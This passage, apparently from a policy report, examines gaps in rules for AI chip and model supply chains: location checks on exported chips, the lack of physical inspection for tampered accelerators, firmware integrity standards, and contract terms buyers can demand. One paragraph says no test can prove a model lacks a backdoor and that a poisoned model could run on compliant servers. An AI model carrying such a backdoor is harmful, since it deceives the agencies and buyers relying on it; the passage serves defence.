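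Location checks cause the sharpest conflict. An American law could require a chip to show where it is, while a country that receives the chip might restrict the export of such data or treat the function as a threat. The June amendment directs the Commerce Department to be flexible in countries with strict data laws. This flexibility could help with privacy rules, but it would not resolve a government's objection to the check itself.

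The largest gap in the rules for accelerators is inspection. None of the rules described here requires anyone to image a sample of chips or measure how many planted changes a laboratory misses. They mostly require companies to have a process, keep a record or avoid certain suppliers. Firmware is better covered, because NIST SP 800-193 describes how a device should check and restore its own code, but buyers usually have to make following it a term of the contract.

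No test can prove that a model has no backdoor, so a purchasing rule could not require such proof. It could require measures that already work against simpler attacks, such as weights in safetensors format and a signature that covers every file in the model's folder. Section 5949 does not cover models, so an agency could run a poisoned model on a fully compliant server.

Buyers can fill some of these gaps themselves. The bank could ask its server supplier for the hash of every device's firmware, a record of each repair, and notice within 72 hours of any suspected tampering. A large cloud company could also ask for the right to choose chips at random and have an independent laboratory destroy and image them. A small customer probably lacks the bargaining power to get such a clause, but several could ask together and share the results.
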